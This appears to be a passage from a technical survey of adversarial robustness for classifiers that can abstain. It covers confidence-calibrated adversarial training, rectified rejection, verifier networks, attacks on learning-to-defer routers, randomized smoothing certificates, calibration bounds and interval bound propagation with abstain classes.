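A constant price ignores how far the attacker has moved the input. In confidence-calibrated adversarial training (CCAT), the method of Stutz and colleagues, the desired confidence depends on that distance. The network has no extra output and abstains when its softmax response is below a threshold. Half of each training batch consists of clean images with their usual labels. The other half consists of images altered to maximize the confidence in a wrong label. If the alteration has size r, up to the budget ε, and there are K labels, the network learns to output

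probability of y = q + (1 − q)/K, and probability of every other label = (1 − q)/K, with q = (1 − r/ε)^10.

The loss is the cross-entropy between this target and the network's output. The target is full confidence in the true label at r = 0 and the uniform distribution over labels at r = ε. With ten labels, the target probability of the true label falls to 41% at r = 0.1ε and to just above 10% at r = 0.5ε.

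Ordinary adversarial training teaches the network to be highly confident in the true label up to distance ε, but does not constrain its confidence beyond that. High confidence in one label cannot extend indefinitely, because some inputs belong to other classes, whereas a uniform distribution can extend in any direction until the network reaches images of another class. Stutz and colleagues therefore chose the uniform distribution, expecting low confidence to carry over to attacks not used in training.

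The CCAT paper also gives an example in which ordinary adversarial training loses clean accuracy. Two inputs with different labels lie exactly ε apart. Adversarial training trains the classifier toward both labels at both points, so it predicts the more common label for both and is always wrong on the rarer input. CCAT instead trains toward the uniform distribution at distance ε, so only the clean inputs determine which label the classifier predicts, and it classifies both correctly. This improves only clean accuracy, because an attacker with budget ε can still turn one input into the other.

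The table gives the reported confidence-thresholded robust error, in percent, for CCAT and ordinary adversarial training (AT). Both classifiers were trained on the same mix of clean and attacked images, with only ℓ∞ attacks of size 0.03 (about 8/255), and could abstain. The ℓ1 norm adds up the changes to all pixels, and the ℓ0 norm counts the changed pixels.

| Attack | SVHN: AT | SVHN: CCAT | CIFAR-10: AT | CIFAR-10: CCAT |
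|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞, 0.03 (as in training) | 56.0 | 39.1 | 62.7 | 68.4 |
| ℓ∞, 0.06 | 88.4 | 53.1 | 93.7 | 92.4 |
| ℓ2, 2 | 99.4 | 29.0 | 98.4 | 52.2 |
| ℓ1, 24 | 99.5 | 31.7 | 98.4 | 58.8 |
| ℓ0, 10 | 73.6 | 3.5 | 74.4 | 23.0 |
| any change to a 3-pixel border | 33.6 | 3.7 | 78.7 | 66.1 |

Low confidence carried over to the ℓ2, ℓ1 and ℓ0 attacks on both datasets. On CIFAR-10, however, CCAT was slightly worse than AT against the attack it was trained on, and doubling that attack's size defeated both. CCAT was more accurate on clean CIFAR-10 images: its error on accepted images was 6.7%, compared with 15.5% for AT. When the attack started from random noise and tried to alter it to get a confident prediction, CCAT accepted none of the results, while AT accepted 75%.

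These figures do not count forced abstentions, which CCAT makes very easy. On SVHN, where the confidence threshold was about 0.6, the confidence of a network that matched its training target exactly would fall below the threshold once an attack used about 6% of the budget, less than half a step on the 0-to-255 pixel scale. Real networks follow the target only roughly, but CCAT is clearly not designed to keep answering correctly under small changes. The reported errors may also be too low, because the attacks on CCAT needed many restarts.

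### Predicting the probability of the true label

An attack can make a network confident in a wrong label, but the network then gives the true label a low probability. *Two Coupled Rejection Metrics Can Tell Adversarial Examples Apart* treats this probability, called the true confidence, as an ideal rejection score. When the softmax response is above 1/2, the true confidence is above 1/2 for correct predictions and below 1/2 for wrong ones. The classifier cannot compute the true confidence without the label, so the paper's method, rectified rejection, trains the network to predict it.

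A small additional branch of the network outputs a number A(x) between 0 and 1. The rectified confidence is

c(x) = softmax response · A(x).

The ideal A(x) is the true label's probability divided by the softmax response. It equals 1 when the prediction is right and is smaller when it is wrong. If p is the true confidence, training adds the loss

−p · log c(x) − (1 − p) · log(1 − c(x))

to an existing form of adversarial training, which can be CCAT. The loss is lowest when c(x) = p. In the standard version, the training attack aims only at the label, not at the new branch.

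The theorem assumes that A(x) is within a factor of 2/(2 − ξ) of its ideal value, for some ξ between 0 and 1. The classifier first abstains unless the softmax response exceeds 1/(2 − ξ). Among the remaining inputs, the rectified confidence is above 1/2 for every correct prediction and below 1/2 for every wrong one, so a second threshold at 1/2 separates them.

For ξ = 0.2, the first threshold is about 0.56 and A(x) may be off by a factor of up to 1.11. If a correct prediction has 60% confidence, the ideal A(x) is 1, so the actual value is at least 0.9 and the rectified confidence is at least 0.54. If a wrong prediction has 60% confidence and the true label has 30%, the ideal A(x) is 0.5, so the actual value is at most 0.56 and the rectified confidence is at most 0.33.

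The theorem's weak point is its assumption about A(x), which must hold at the altered input, where nobody can check it without the true label. An attacker who knows the method will look for inputs where A(x) is too high, and the theorem does not limit how many exist. By analogy with known accuracies on 10 and 100 labels, the paper estimates that a branch accurate to ξ = 0.1 is about as hard to learn as a classifier with 20 labels, and so might be accurate enough on 70% to 90% of CIFAR test images. For accuracy throughout a ball, the paper refers to the much lower success rates of certified classifiers.

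The experiments also show how far the learned score is from the ideal one. Under a ten-step PGD attack on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, an adversarially trained ResNet-18 labeled 53.6% of the images correctly without abstaining. With thresholds that reject at most 5% of correct predictions, accuracy on the answered images was as follows.

| Score compared with the threshold | Accuracy of answers |
|---|---|
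| softmax response | 57.2% |
| rectified confidence | 58.4% |
| true confidence (requires the true label) | 88.8% |

Rectified rejection gained about one point out of a possible 32. These tests used only the rectified confidence, not the theorem's other threshold. The figure under AutoAttack is much higher, at 84.3%, but AutoAttack returns the original image whenever it fails to change the label, so many of the accepted images were clean.

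The small lead over a softmax threshold remained under attacks on both the label and the score. In another adaptive test, the attacker had to change the predicted label and also raise the rectified confidence above its median on the training images. This required ℓ∞ perturbations 2.6 times as large as those needed to change the label alone. But a threshold at the median would reject half of the training images, and a lower, more practical threshold would be easier for an attacker to pass.

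### A second network that checks the first

The most recent method, *Learning to Verify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026), leaves the deployed classifier unchanged and trains a separate verifier network, which starts as a copy of the classifier. The training attack searches for an image that the classifier assigns to a chosen wrong class and for which the verifier no longer predicts the true label. It also pushes the classifier's internal activations toward those typical of clean images from that wrong class. The verifier then learns to give these images their true labels, while a loss term keeps its outputs on clean images close to the classifier's.

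At test time, the system abstains if the verifier gives the classifier's predicted label a probability below the threshold for that label. The thresholds are set to reject about 5% of clean images.

Vashagh and Razavi-Far attacked each defense through its own score, at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. On CIFAR-10, the system accepted 57.2% of the images that fooled the classifier. A softmax threshold on the classifier accepted 99.4%, and three other scores accepted at least 98%. Trained without attacks on the verifier, the system accepted 99.8%. Imitating internal activations raised clean accuracy but made detection worse, since the system accepted only 51.1% without it.

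The comparison favors the verifier because none of the rival scores came from an adversarially trained network. The verifier is an adversarially trained classifier that detects attacks by recovering the true label, which fits Tramèr's argument that detection is about as hard as classification. The experiments leave out one natural rival, an adversarially trained classifier with a softmax threshold. The attacks also aimed at only one preassigned wrong label per image, and an attacker who could choose among all nine would probably succeed more often.

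Against ℓ2 attacks of length up to 3, the system accepted 95.6% of the successful attacks on CIFAR-10. The verifier was trained only on ℓ∞ attacks, but the size of the ℓ2 attacks may matter as much as the change of norm. Changing every value of a 32 × 32 color image by 8/255 gives an ℓ2 length of only 1.7, so the test allowed much larger changes than the training. On STL-10, whose original images are 96 × 96, the same calculation gives 5.2, and the system accepted only 37.6% of the successful attacks.

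### Attacks on systems that choose an expert

In systems that can defer to several experts, a component called the router scores the main model and each expert for every input, then sends the input to the one with the highest score. Abstention is deferral to a single expert, such as a doctor who sees every case the model does not answer.

*Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer* studies routers trained after the model and the experts are fixed. For a given input, the cost of each candidate j (the model or an expert) combines its error with any fee for consulting it. Let τⱼ be the sum of the other candidates' costs, which is large when j is a good choice by comparison. Let Φ(x, j) be a loss that is small when the router scores j clearly above the other candidates. Ordinary training minimizes the sum of τⱼ · Φ(x, j) over all candidates.

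An untargeted attack chooses x′ in the ball to maximize this same sum, which steers the input away from good candidates. A targeted attack minimizes Φ(x′, t) for a chosen candidate t. For example, a specialist who earns a fee per case could profit from an attack that sends them more cases.

The defense, SARD, trains the router to keep its preferences stable. Let D(x, j) be the list of differences between the router's score for j and its scores for the other candidates. Up to a scale factor on the scores, SARD minimizes the sum over j of

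τⱼ · ( Φ(x, j) + ν · max of ‖D(x′, j) − D(x, j)‖ over x′ in B(x, ε) ),

plus a penalty on the router's complexity. The first part rewards good choices on clean inputs. The second penalizes any change in the differences under attack, and ν sets its weight. The rule at test time stays the same.

In the main experiment, the system classified CIFAR-100 images with a small network and three simulated experts. Each expert was right 94% of the time on its assigned classes, and expert 3 had only a few classes. The table compares the accuracy of SARD and an earlier router without a defense.

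| Attack on the router | Earlier router | SARD |
|---|---|---|
| none | 72.8% | 67.0% |
| untargeted | 17.2% | 49.8% |
| toward expert 1 | 54.4% | 62.4% |
| toward expert 2 | 45.4% | 62.1% |
| toward expert 3 | 13.4% | 64.8% |

In house price prediction, the untargeted attack raised the earlier router's typical error from 0.17 to 0.29, while SARD's stayed at 0.17. In object detection, the earlier router's score fell from 44.4 to 9.7, while SARD's fell from 43.9 to 39.0.

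All these tests assume that the attack affects only the router, and that the model and the experts answer as if they had received the clean input. A person may well give the same answer for the clean and altered inputs. But if the attacker alters the image, the model also receives the altered version and may mislabel it, so the real damage could be greater than the table shows. *Adversarial Robustness in One-Stage Learning-to-Defer* (Montreuil, Yu and colleagues, 2026) extends the attacks and the defense to systems that train the model and the router together, where an attack can change the prediction as well as the choice of expert. *Towards Robust Human–AI Decision-Making via Learning-to-Defer* (Montreuil, 2026) lists routing single tokens in language models as ongoing work.

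### What a consistency guarantee promises

SARD's training loss is guaranteed to be consistent, meaning that minimizing it also minimizes the true loss. The true loss is the cost of the candidate the router chooses under attack. It jumps whenever that choice changes, so gradient methods cannot minimize it, and training uses a continuous surrogate instead. An inconsistent surrogate can produce a bad router even with unlimited data and perfect optimization.

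*Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer* proves a bound for one surrogate, the margin loss. If certain gaps are zero,

true loss − best true loss ≤ constant · (margin loss − best margin loss) + excess error of the main model.

The gaps measure how far the best single router falls short, on average, of using the best router for each input. They are zero if the router can be any function. A finite network cannot represent every function, so its gaps may be positive, and the theorem does not show how to measure them.

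Even without gaps, the bound compares a router only with the best possible one. If every router does badly under attack, a router that does just as badly satisfies the bound. The bound also requires the margin loss, taken at the worst point in each ball, to be close to its minimum over the whole input distribution. Training uses a finite sample and searches each ball with an attack that may miss the worst point, so nobody knows how close a given network's loss is to that minimum.

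SARD minimizes a convex upper bound on the margin loss, because the margin loss itself is not convex and is hard to minimize. The corresponding result compares the value of this upper bound with the minimum of the margin loss, which may be lower than the upper bound's own minimum. If it is lower, the right-hand side stays above zero even after perfect training, and the result does not establish consistency.

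*Towards Calibrated Losses for Adversarial Robust Reject Option Classification* (2024) cites a proof by Bao and colleagues that no convex surrogate loss is calibrated for linear classifiers with two labels under attack. Calibration is closely tied to consistency. The proof does not cover routers, deep networks or classifiers that can abstain, but it concerns the same kind of linear model as ATRO's bound, and ATRO's loss is also convex. ATRO's bound limits how much the surrogate loss can grow on new inputs, but it does not show that a low surrogate loss means few wrong acceptances.

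## Randomized smoothing and what its abstentions guarantee

Randomized smoothing replaces a network's answer with a majority vote over its answers on many noisy copies of the input. A small change to the input shifts the distribution of noisy copies only slightly, so it cannot overturn a clear majority. Each input therefore gets its own guarantee, which holds for any network and against every attack up to a stated distance. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proved exactly how large a change a given majority can withstand.

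### The vote and its two procedures

Let the base classifier f be any classifier. For each label c, let p_c(x) be the probability that f outputs c after we add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value of x. The smoothed classifier g returns the label with the largest p_c(x).

Nobody can compute these probabilities exactly for a deep network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate them by sampling. Their procedure PREDICT works as follows:

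1. Add fresh noise to n copies of x and label each copy with f.
2. Count the votes for the most common label and for the runner-up.
3. Compute how likely a split at least this uneven would be if the two labels were equally probable (a two-sided binomial test). If this p-value is at most α, return the most common label. Otherwise abstain.

The probability that PREDICT returns a label other than g(x) is at most α. With α = 0.001, some possible votes turn out like this:

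| Samples | Top label | Runner-up | p-value | PREDICT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60 | 40 | 0.057 | abstains |
| 100 | 67 | 33 | 0.0009 | answers |
| 100 | 70 | 30 | 0.00008 | answers |
| 100 | 40 | 10 | 0.00002 | answers |
| 1,000 | 600 | 400 | below 0.000001 | answers |

A second procedure, CERTIFY, also returns a radius within which g cannot change its label:

1. Guess the top label from a small sample, usually 100 noisy copies.
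2. Label a larger fresh sample, usually 100,000 copies, and count the votes for the guessed label.
3. From this count, compute a lower bound p on the label's true probability that holds with confidence 1 − α.
4. If p is above 1/2, return the label and the radius R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p). Otherwise abstain.

Here Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. If 90,300 of 100,000 copies get the same label, p is about 0.9. Since Φ⁻¹(0.9) = 1.28, the ℓ2 radius at σ = 0.5 is 0.64. CERTIFY requires an absolute majority, so it would abstain on the 40–10 vote in the table.

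The proof looks for the base classifier that an attacker would like best. Among all classifiers that give the top label probability p around x, the worst one for a shift of length d splits the space with a flat boundary at right angles to the shift. The shifted cloud then gives the label a probability of

Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ ),

and every other base classifier gives it at least that much. With p = 0.9 and σ = 0.5, a shift of 0.5 leaves at least 61%, and the guaranteed share falls to 50% at a shift of 0.64. No larger radius is possible without knowing more about f than p.

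The number of samples limits the radius even when the vote is unanimous. After 100 unanimous votes, the lower bound p is 0.933 and the radius is 1.5σ; after 100,000, they are 0.99993 and 3.8σ. A missing or small certificate does not prove that an input is vulnerable. Cohen and colleagues construct a smoothed classifier that returns the same label everywhere, even though the theorem certifies only an arbitrarily small radius around one of its inputs.

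### Close votes, low confidence and detected attacks

PREDICT abstains when it has too few samples to tell which label leads, whereas a selective classifier with a confidence threshold abstains when the leading label's share is below the threshold. Suppose the true split between two labels is 52% to 48%. PREDICT will almost always abstain with 100 samples and almost always answer with 100,000, but a classifier that requires 90% of the votes should abstain however many samples it takes.

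An attack detector abstains when an input looks altered. Neither PREDICT nor CERTIFY checks for this. PREDICT abstains when the vote is close, even if the image is clean, and returns the wrong label if an altered image produces a clear vote for it.

Cohen and colleagues measured how PREDICT's results on ImageNet depend on the number of samples, with σ = 0.25 and α = 0.001. The last column can be calculated from the others.

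| Samples | Correct | Wrong | Abstains | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 65% | 23% | 12% | 26% |
| 1,000 | 68% | 28% | 4% | 29% |
| 10,000 | 69% | 30% | 1% | 30% |

The additional samples replaced abstentions on 11% of the images with answers, and more than half of those answers were wrong. Close votes therefore indicate likely errors, and using a small sample filters out some of these errors by accident. An operator who wants to filter them out should set a threshold on the vote instead, because it would still work with more samples.

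Almost all the wrong answers in the table agree with a vote over 100,000 samples, so they come from the smoothed classifier, not from sampling. CERTIFY can still return a radius for these inputs, because the certificate guarantees that the label stays the same within the radius, not that it is correct. If CERTIFY abstains on an input, it guarantees nothing, and a nearby input may receive any label, even by a large majority.

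### Forced abstention inside the certified radius

The radius applies to g, which never abstains, but a deployed system runs PREDICT, which can. Cohen and colleagues point out that an attacker can exploit this by moving the input to a point where the top label has just over half the votes. PREDICT then abstains at a high rate, even though g's label has not changed.

In the earlier example, with p = 0.9 and σ = 0.5, a shift of 0.5 is well inside the certified radius of 0.64. In the worst case, it leaves the right label with 61% of the votes. With 100 samples, PREDICT needs 67 votes for one label in a two-way split, so it would abstain about 87% of the time. With 10,000 samples, it needs just under 52% of the votes and would almost certainly answer. More samples therefore protect against this kind of forced abstention, but they slow each prediction from 0.15 seconds with 100 samples to 15 seconds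 with 10,000 on the hardware that Cohen and colleagues used.

They suggest certifying a radius within which the top label keeps a margin. If its probability is still 80%, PREDICT will almost always answer even with 100 samples. The radius for this is

0.5 · ( Φ⁻¹(0.9) − Φ⁻¹(0.8) ) = 0.22,

about a third of the radius for the label alone.

The usual measure is certified accuracy at radius r, the share of test inputs for which CERTIFY returns the correct label and a radius of at least r. For a system that runs PREDICT, certified accuracy bounds the robust error with detection, apart from sampling errors and close votes on clean inputs. It does not bound the standard robust error, which also counts forced abstentions.

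### Certifying that an abstention persists

The certificates so far start from an input that the classifier answers. If the classifier abstains on an input, a small change to that input could produce a confident wrong answer. The same mathematics can rule this out if the classifier answers only when one label's probability reaches a threshold τ.

Cohen and colleagues mention a more general result, published after theirs: when an input moves by a distance d, Φ⁻¹ of each class probability changes by at most d/σ. Hence, for every label c,

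p_c(x′) ≤ Φ( Φ⁻¹(p_c(x)) + d/σ ).

Suppose no label has a probability above q at x. For any label to reach the threshold τ, the right-hand side must reach τ, which requires a shift of at least

σ · ( Φ⁻¹(τ) − Φ⁻¹(q) ).

With q = 0.6, τ = 0.9 and σ = 0.5, this is 0.5 · (1.28 − 0.25) = 0.51. No shift below 0.51 can make the classifier answer, so none can cause a wrong acceptance. In the ten-input example at the start, this certificate could show that an input is like input 10, where the classifier always abstains, rather than input 9, where an attacker can turn an abstention into an error.

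| Largest class probability | Abstention certified for shifts below |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.64 |
| 0.6 | 0.51 |
| 0.7 | 0.38 |
| 0.8 | 0.22 |
| 0.89 | 0.03 |

Abstentions just below the threshold have almost no protection. Raising the threshold protects them better, but it also makes abstentions easier to force. For example, if an input's label has a probability of 97%, again with σ = 0.5, the label is safe up to a shift of 0.94 without a threshold. With τ = 0.9, the classifier is guaranteed to keep answering only up to 0.30, but no wrong label can reach the threshold before 1.58. Both distances differ from 0.94 by σ · Φ⁻¹(τ), which is 0.64 here. The threshold thus acts like a band of abstention of that width, as in Chen and colleagues' theorem, except that the classifier does not have to search for a nearby change of label.

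A long certified distance for abstentions can also be a bad sign. If a base classifier cannot recognize anything under noise, its votes scatter over all labels, and the smoothed classifier abstains on every input and keeps abstaining under large perturbations. The certified distances therefore mean little unless coverage on clean inputs is reported with them.

All these distances assume exact probabilities. In practice, the defender needs an upper bound on every class probability at the original input. With ten classes and 10,000 samples, if the most frequent class receives 58% of the samples, all ten probabilities can be bounded below 60% with a failure probability of 0.001. The rule for answering also relies on samples, so it should require a lower bound above τ. This bound can fail too, and the total failure probability is at most the sum of the two, even if the failures are correlated.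 *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) adds failure probabilities in the same way for a system in which one smoothed model selects the noise level and another classifies the input.

The failure probability applies to each query, so an attacker can raise the odds of success by trying repeatedly. If the true probability at 1,000 altered inputs lies just below the threshold and each has a 0.001 chance of being answered anyway, the attacker has a 63% chance of getting at least one answer. *LipNeXt* (2026), which develops certificates without random sampling, argues that even a false-certificate rate below 0.1% makes smoothing unsuitable where security is critical. That objection seems too strong, because the rate can be reduced with little loss of certified radius. Lowering α from one in a thousand to one in a million reduces the radius certified by 100,000 unanimous votes from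 3.8σ to 3.6σ. *LipNeXt* also objects that each certificate takes thousands or tens of thousands of runs of the network, which is harder to answer.

### Bounds on the confidence score

A vote doesn't reflect how confident the base classifier was in its label for each noisy copy. If every copy gets the same label with a softmax response of 51%, the vote is unanimous and the certified radius is as large as the sample allows. *Certifying Confidence via Randomized Smoothing* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2020) found little correlation between certified radius and softmax score on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Many ImageNet images had a low score but a radius near the maximum of about 0.95, so the radius is a poor substitute for a confidence score.

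Kumar and colleagues average the softmax scores over the noisy copies instead of counting votes. This is possible because smoothing limits the change in the average of any bounded function, whatever the base model, as *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) puts it. If the average confidence in a label is e, then after a shift of length d it lies between

Φ( Φ⁻¹(e) − d/σ ) and Φ( Φ⁻¹(e) + d/σ ).

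With e = 0.9, σ = 0.5 and d = 0.25, the confidence stays between 78% and 96%, so a classifier with a threshold of 75% would keep answering. The lower limit protects against forced abstention, and the upper limit protects against a wrong acceptance when it is applied to every label of an input whose confidence is below the threshold.

These limits allow for the worst case, in which the score is 1 on one side of a boundary and 0 on the other. Real scores are usually less extreme, and Kumar and colleagues obtain tighter limits by using the whole distribution of scores. For score levels s₁ < s₂ < … < sₙ, they estimate how often the score reaches each level, apply the same worst-case shift to each of these probabilities, and add up the results.

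The clearest example is a classifier that gives every noisy copy a score of 0.55. At σ = 0.5, the average alone guarantees that the score stays above 0.5 for shifts up to 0.06. If the defender knew the full distribution of scores exactly, the radius would be infinite, since the score is 0.55 everywhere. With 100,000 samples, sampling error reduces the two radii to 0.055 and 0.58, still a tenfold difference.

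On both datasets, the distribution-based method certified noticeably more images than the average-based one. The experiments cover only the lower limit, so they show how well smoothing prevents forced abstentions, but not how well it keeps doubtful inputs from passing the threshold. Kumar and colleagues also state that their method does not guarantee calibration. A classifier can be wrong with 95% confidence, and certifying that its confidence will stay above 90% does not make the error less serious.

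### Bounds on calibration

An attack that cannot change a classifier's labels can still worsen its calibration. In *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks*, Emde, Pinto and colleagues (2024) raised the calibration error of an adversarially trained ImageNet network from 9.0% to 13.5% without changing any label, using attacks with an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255. They then combined Kumar and colleagues' limits on individual scores into a limit for a whole set of predictions.

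They start with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the confidence and the result, where a correct prediction counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower is better. If the labels are certified, the attacker can change only the confidence, and does the most damage by pushing each correct prediction to its lower limit and each wrong one to its upper limit. The worst possible Brier score is therefore

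( sum of (1 − lower limit)² over correct predictions + sum of (upper limit)² over wrong ones ) / N.

Suppose a classifier makes ten predictions with 90% confidence and nine are correct. It is perfectly calibrated, with a Brier score of 0.09. If an attacker can move each confidence only within the limits of 78% and 96% from the example above, the worst possible Brier score is 0.135. The expected calibration error can rise from 0 to 29%, because the attacker can move the correct and wrong predictions into separate groups whose confidence doesn't match their accuracy.

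The worst calibration error is generally hard to find, because moving a prediction from one group to another changes the averages of both. Emde and colleagues search for it with a numerical solver that may miss it, so their figure for the calibration error is an estimate. Their figure for the Brier score is a bound, subject to sampling error. The table gives their results on CIFAR-10, using the best-calibrated models among those within three percentage points of the highest certified accuracy. Calibration training means fine-tuning on images altered to worsen calibration, and each figure is the better of two versions.

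| ℓ2 radius | Certified accuracy | Worst calibration error: ordinary adversarial training | Worst calibration error: calibration training | Worst Brier score: ordinary | Worst Brier score: calibration training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 83–86% | 10.9% | 10.0% | 0.087 | 0.081 |
| 0.20 | 74–78% | 27.8% | 27.1% | 0.109 | 0.102 |
| 0.50 | 56–59% | 49.3% | 41.3% | 0.289 | 0.194 |
| 1.00 | 35–38% | 56.4% | 47.1% | 0.363 | 0.249 |

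At a radius of 0.5, the estimated worst gap between confidence and accuracy is more than 40 percentage points even after calibration training, so a user could learn very little from a stated confidence of 90%. On ImageNet, calibration training improved the results by only one or two points. The figures also exclude every input whose label has no certificate at that radius, and a selective classifier should often abstain on those inputs. The limits on individual scores are more useful to a selective classifier than the overall gap, because it can compare them directly with its threshold.

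### Certified accuracy so far

Most of the progress since 2019 has come from better base classifiers, while the radius formula has stayed the same. The leading method uses a diffusion model, a network trained to turn noise into images, to remove the noise before classification. The cleaned image still differs from the original, and an ordinary classifier may misclassify it as a result. In *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) therefore search for noise that the diffusion model removes badly and fine-tune the classifier on the resulting images.

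The table compares certified accuracy on ImageNet. The middle row shows an earlier version of the denoising method, which fine-tunes on random noise. Its figures come from the same paper.

| Method | ℓ2 radius 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | 49% | 37% | 19% | 12% |
| Denoising, random noise | 68% | 59% | 39% | 22% |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues | 74% | 64% | 40% | 29% |

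The figures in the bottom row are among the highest for ImageNet, but they come from only 100 test images, so the 74% figure has a margin of error of about nine points. On CIFAR-10, the same method certified 62.8% of 500 images at a radius of 0.5 and 46.6% at 1.0. An older method without a denoiser certified slightly more at 0.5 (63.4%).

Each row also combines classifiers with different noise levels, and no single classifier achieves all of its figures. In tests by Sun and colleagues on CIFAR-10, a classifier with σ = 0.25 had a certified accuracy of 57% at a radius of 0.5 and 0% at 1.0, because even a unanimous vote of 10,000 samples certifies a radius of only 0.8 at that noise level. With σ = 1.0, the figures were 32% and 19%. Their own system chooses the noise level for each image. On ImageNet, it reached 60.6% at 0.5 and 48.0% at 1.0, which beat an earlier system of the same kind but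 not a fixed σ of 0.5, which reached 64.4% and 52.4%. Certifying one CIFAR-10 image took 23 seconds with their system and 14 seconds with ordinary smoothing.

*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports much higher figures on CIFAR-10, from 84.3% at a radius of 0.5 to 76.1% at 3.0. These figures are not comparable with those above, because they use ℓ1 radii, which cover fewer changes than ℓ2 radii of the same size, and because the method computes the effect of the noise through a linear approximation of the network.

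The ℓ2 radii are also small compared with the ℓ∞ budgets in most attack experiments. An ℓ2 radius of 1.0 allows a change of 255/255 to one pixel value, or of 8/255 to about 1,000 values. An ImageNet image of the usual size has about 150,000 values. If the attacker changes all of them equally, a radius of 0.5 allows a change of about 0.33/255 per value, and a radius of 3.0 allows about 2/255. Covering the common ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 would take an ℓ2 radius of about 12.

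## Verified bounds that count abstention as a safe output

Verification methods compute bounds on a network's scores over the whole ε-ball instead of sampling noisy copies of the input. Their certificates hold with certainty and can cover ℓ∞ budgets such as 8/255 directly. A verifier usually tries to prove that the true label has the highest score everywhere in the ball. If the network may abstain, the verifier only has to prove that every input in the ball gets either the true label or an abstention.

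### Interval bounds on two neurons

Checking a ball exactly is NP-hard, as *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) notes, so no known method can do it quickly for every large network. Interval bound propagation (IBP), which *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (2018) used in training, approximates the check in about the time it takes to run the network twice. It replaces every number in the network with an interval that must contain it, and passes these intervals from layer to layer.

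Suppose the input is (4, 2) and the attacker may change each number by up to 1. The first number, x₁, then lies between 3 and 5, and the second, x₂, between 1 and 3. The network has two neurons:

h₁ = max(x₁ − x₂, 0) and h₂ = max(x₁ + x₂ − 5, 0).

The difference x₁ − x₂ is smallest at 3 − 3 = 0 and largest at 5 − 1 = 4, so h₁ lies between 0 and 4. In the same way, x₁ + x₂ − 5 lies between −1 and 3, so h₂ lies between 0 and 3. The network computes three scores from these neurons and chooses the output with the highest score:

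- true label: h₁
- abstention: 3.5 − h₁
- wrong label: 0.5 · h₂

On the original input, the true label scores 2, abstention 1.5 and the wrong label 0.5, so the network is right. At (3, 3), the scores are 0, 3.5 and 0.5. The true label scores below the wrong one there, so no verifier could prove that the true label always scores highest. But the network abstains at that point, and the intervals prove that it never gives the wrong label, because the larger of h₁ and 3.5 − h₁ is always at least 1.75, while the wrong label's score is at most 1.5.

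IBP can also fail to prove a guarantee that holds. If the wrong label's score were 0.6 · h₂, its upper limit would be 1.8, and the proof would fail. Yet the score reaches 1.8 only at (5, 3), where the true label scores 2, and the network still never gives the wrong label in the ball. The proof fails because IBP does not account for both neurons depending on the same input. The resulting slack grows with every layer, which limits the method to fairly small networks trained to keep the intervals narrow.

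### One abstain class or several

Sheikholeslami, Lotfi and Kolter (2021), in *Provably Robust Classification of Adversarial Examples with Detection*, added an abstain class to a network and extended IBP to cover it. Let z_y be the score of the true label, z_a the score of the abstain class and z_k the score of a wrong label k. The network passes if

max( z_y(x′), z_a(x′) ) > z_k(x′) for every x′ in B(x, ε) and every wrong label k.

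An ordinary certificate requires z_y alone to exceed every z_k, so any network that meets that condition also meets this one. The new condition is easier to meet because z_y can exceed every z_k in one part of the ball and the abstain class's logit can do so in another.

The verifier can prove an input safe by finding, for each wrong label k, a weight w between 0 and 1 such that w · z_y + (1 − w) · z_a exceeds z_k throughout the intervals. The larger of z_y and z_a is never below their weighted average, so it also exceeds z_k, and the verifier does not need to find where each one is larger. In the two-neuron example, w = 1/2 makes the weighted average exactly 1.75 everywhere.

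*Improving Adversarial Robustness via Joint Classification and Multiple Explicit Detection Classes* (Baharlouei et al., 2022) shows that one abstain class may be too few. In its example, clean inputs cluster around 0 on a line and attacks around −10 and 10, with twice as many attacks as clean inputs. A network with no hidden layers and one abstain class can separate the clean inputs from the attacks on only one side, so it gets about 34% of inputs wrong. Adding a second abstain class reduces this to less than 1%.

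An extra layer could merge several abstain classes into one, but it would also loosen the intervals. In a test with 400 points, IBP failed on 13 for a network with two abstain classes and on 21 for a network with one more layer and a single abstain class.

Training does not always use the additional classes. In the example on the line, it can get stuck with both abstain classes cutting off the same side. On CIFAR-10, a shallow network improved with up to four abstain classes, but with ten it did worse than with one, because several had learned to detect the same attacks. Baharlouei and colleagues call this model degeneracy. To counter it, they penalize any abstain class whose average weight in the verifier's calculation is too low. With the penalty, ten classes worked about as well as four had without it.

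The table shows their results for deeper networks on CIFAR-10. "Certified" is the share of images for which the verifier proved the network's condition. IBP-CROWN is a version of IBP with tighter bounds, and β-CROWN is a slower verifier that treats on and off as separate cases for neurons whose state is uncertain.

| Network | Clean accuracy, 8/255 | Certified, 8/255 | Clean accuracy, 16/255 | Certified, 16/255 |
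|---|---|---|---|---|
| No abstain class, IBP | 49.5% | 31.6% | 31.0% | 21.9% |
| No abstain class, IBP-CROWN | 46.0% | 33.1% | 33.9% | 23.2% |
| One abstain class | 44.4% | 36.4% | 33.6% | 32.1% |
| Several abstain classes, IBP | 43.3% | 38.6% | 33.8% | 35.4% |
| Several abstain classes, β-CROWN | 43.3% | 42.5% | 33.8% | 37.2% |

Compared with IBP-CROWN, one abstain class raised the certified share by 3 points at 8/255 and 9 points at 16/255, and lowered clean accuracy by less than two points. The last two rows describe the same networks, so the better verifier accounts for much of the improvement over a single abstain class. Making the networks verifiable greatly reduced their clean accuracy. The ordinary CIFAR-10 network that Geifman and El-Yaniv tested was right on 93.5% of clean images, about twice as many as any network in the table.

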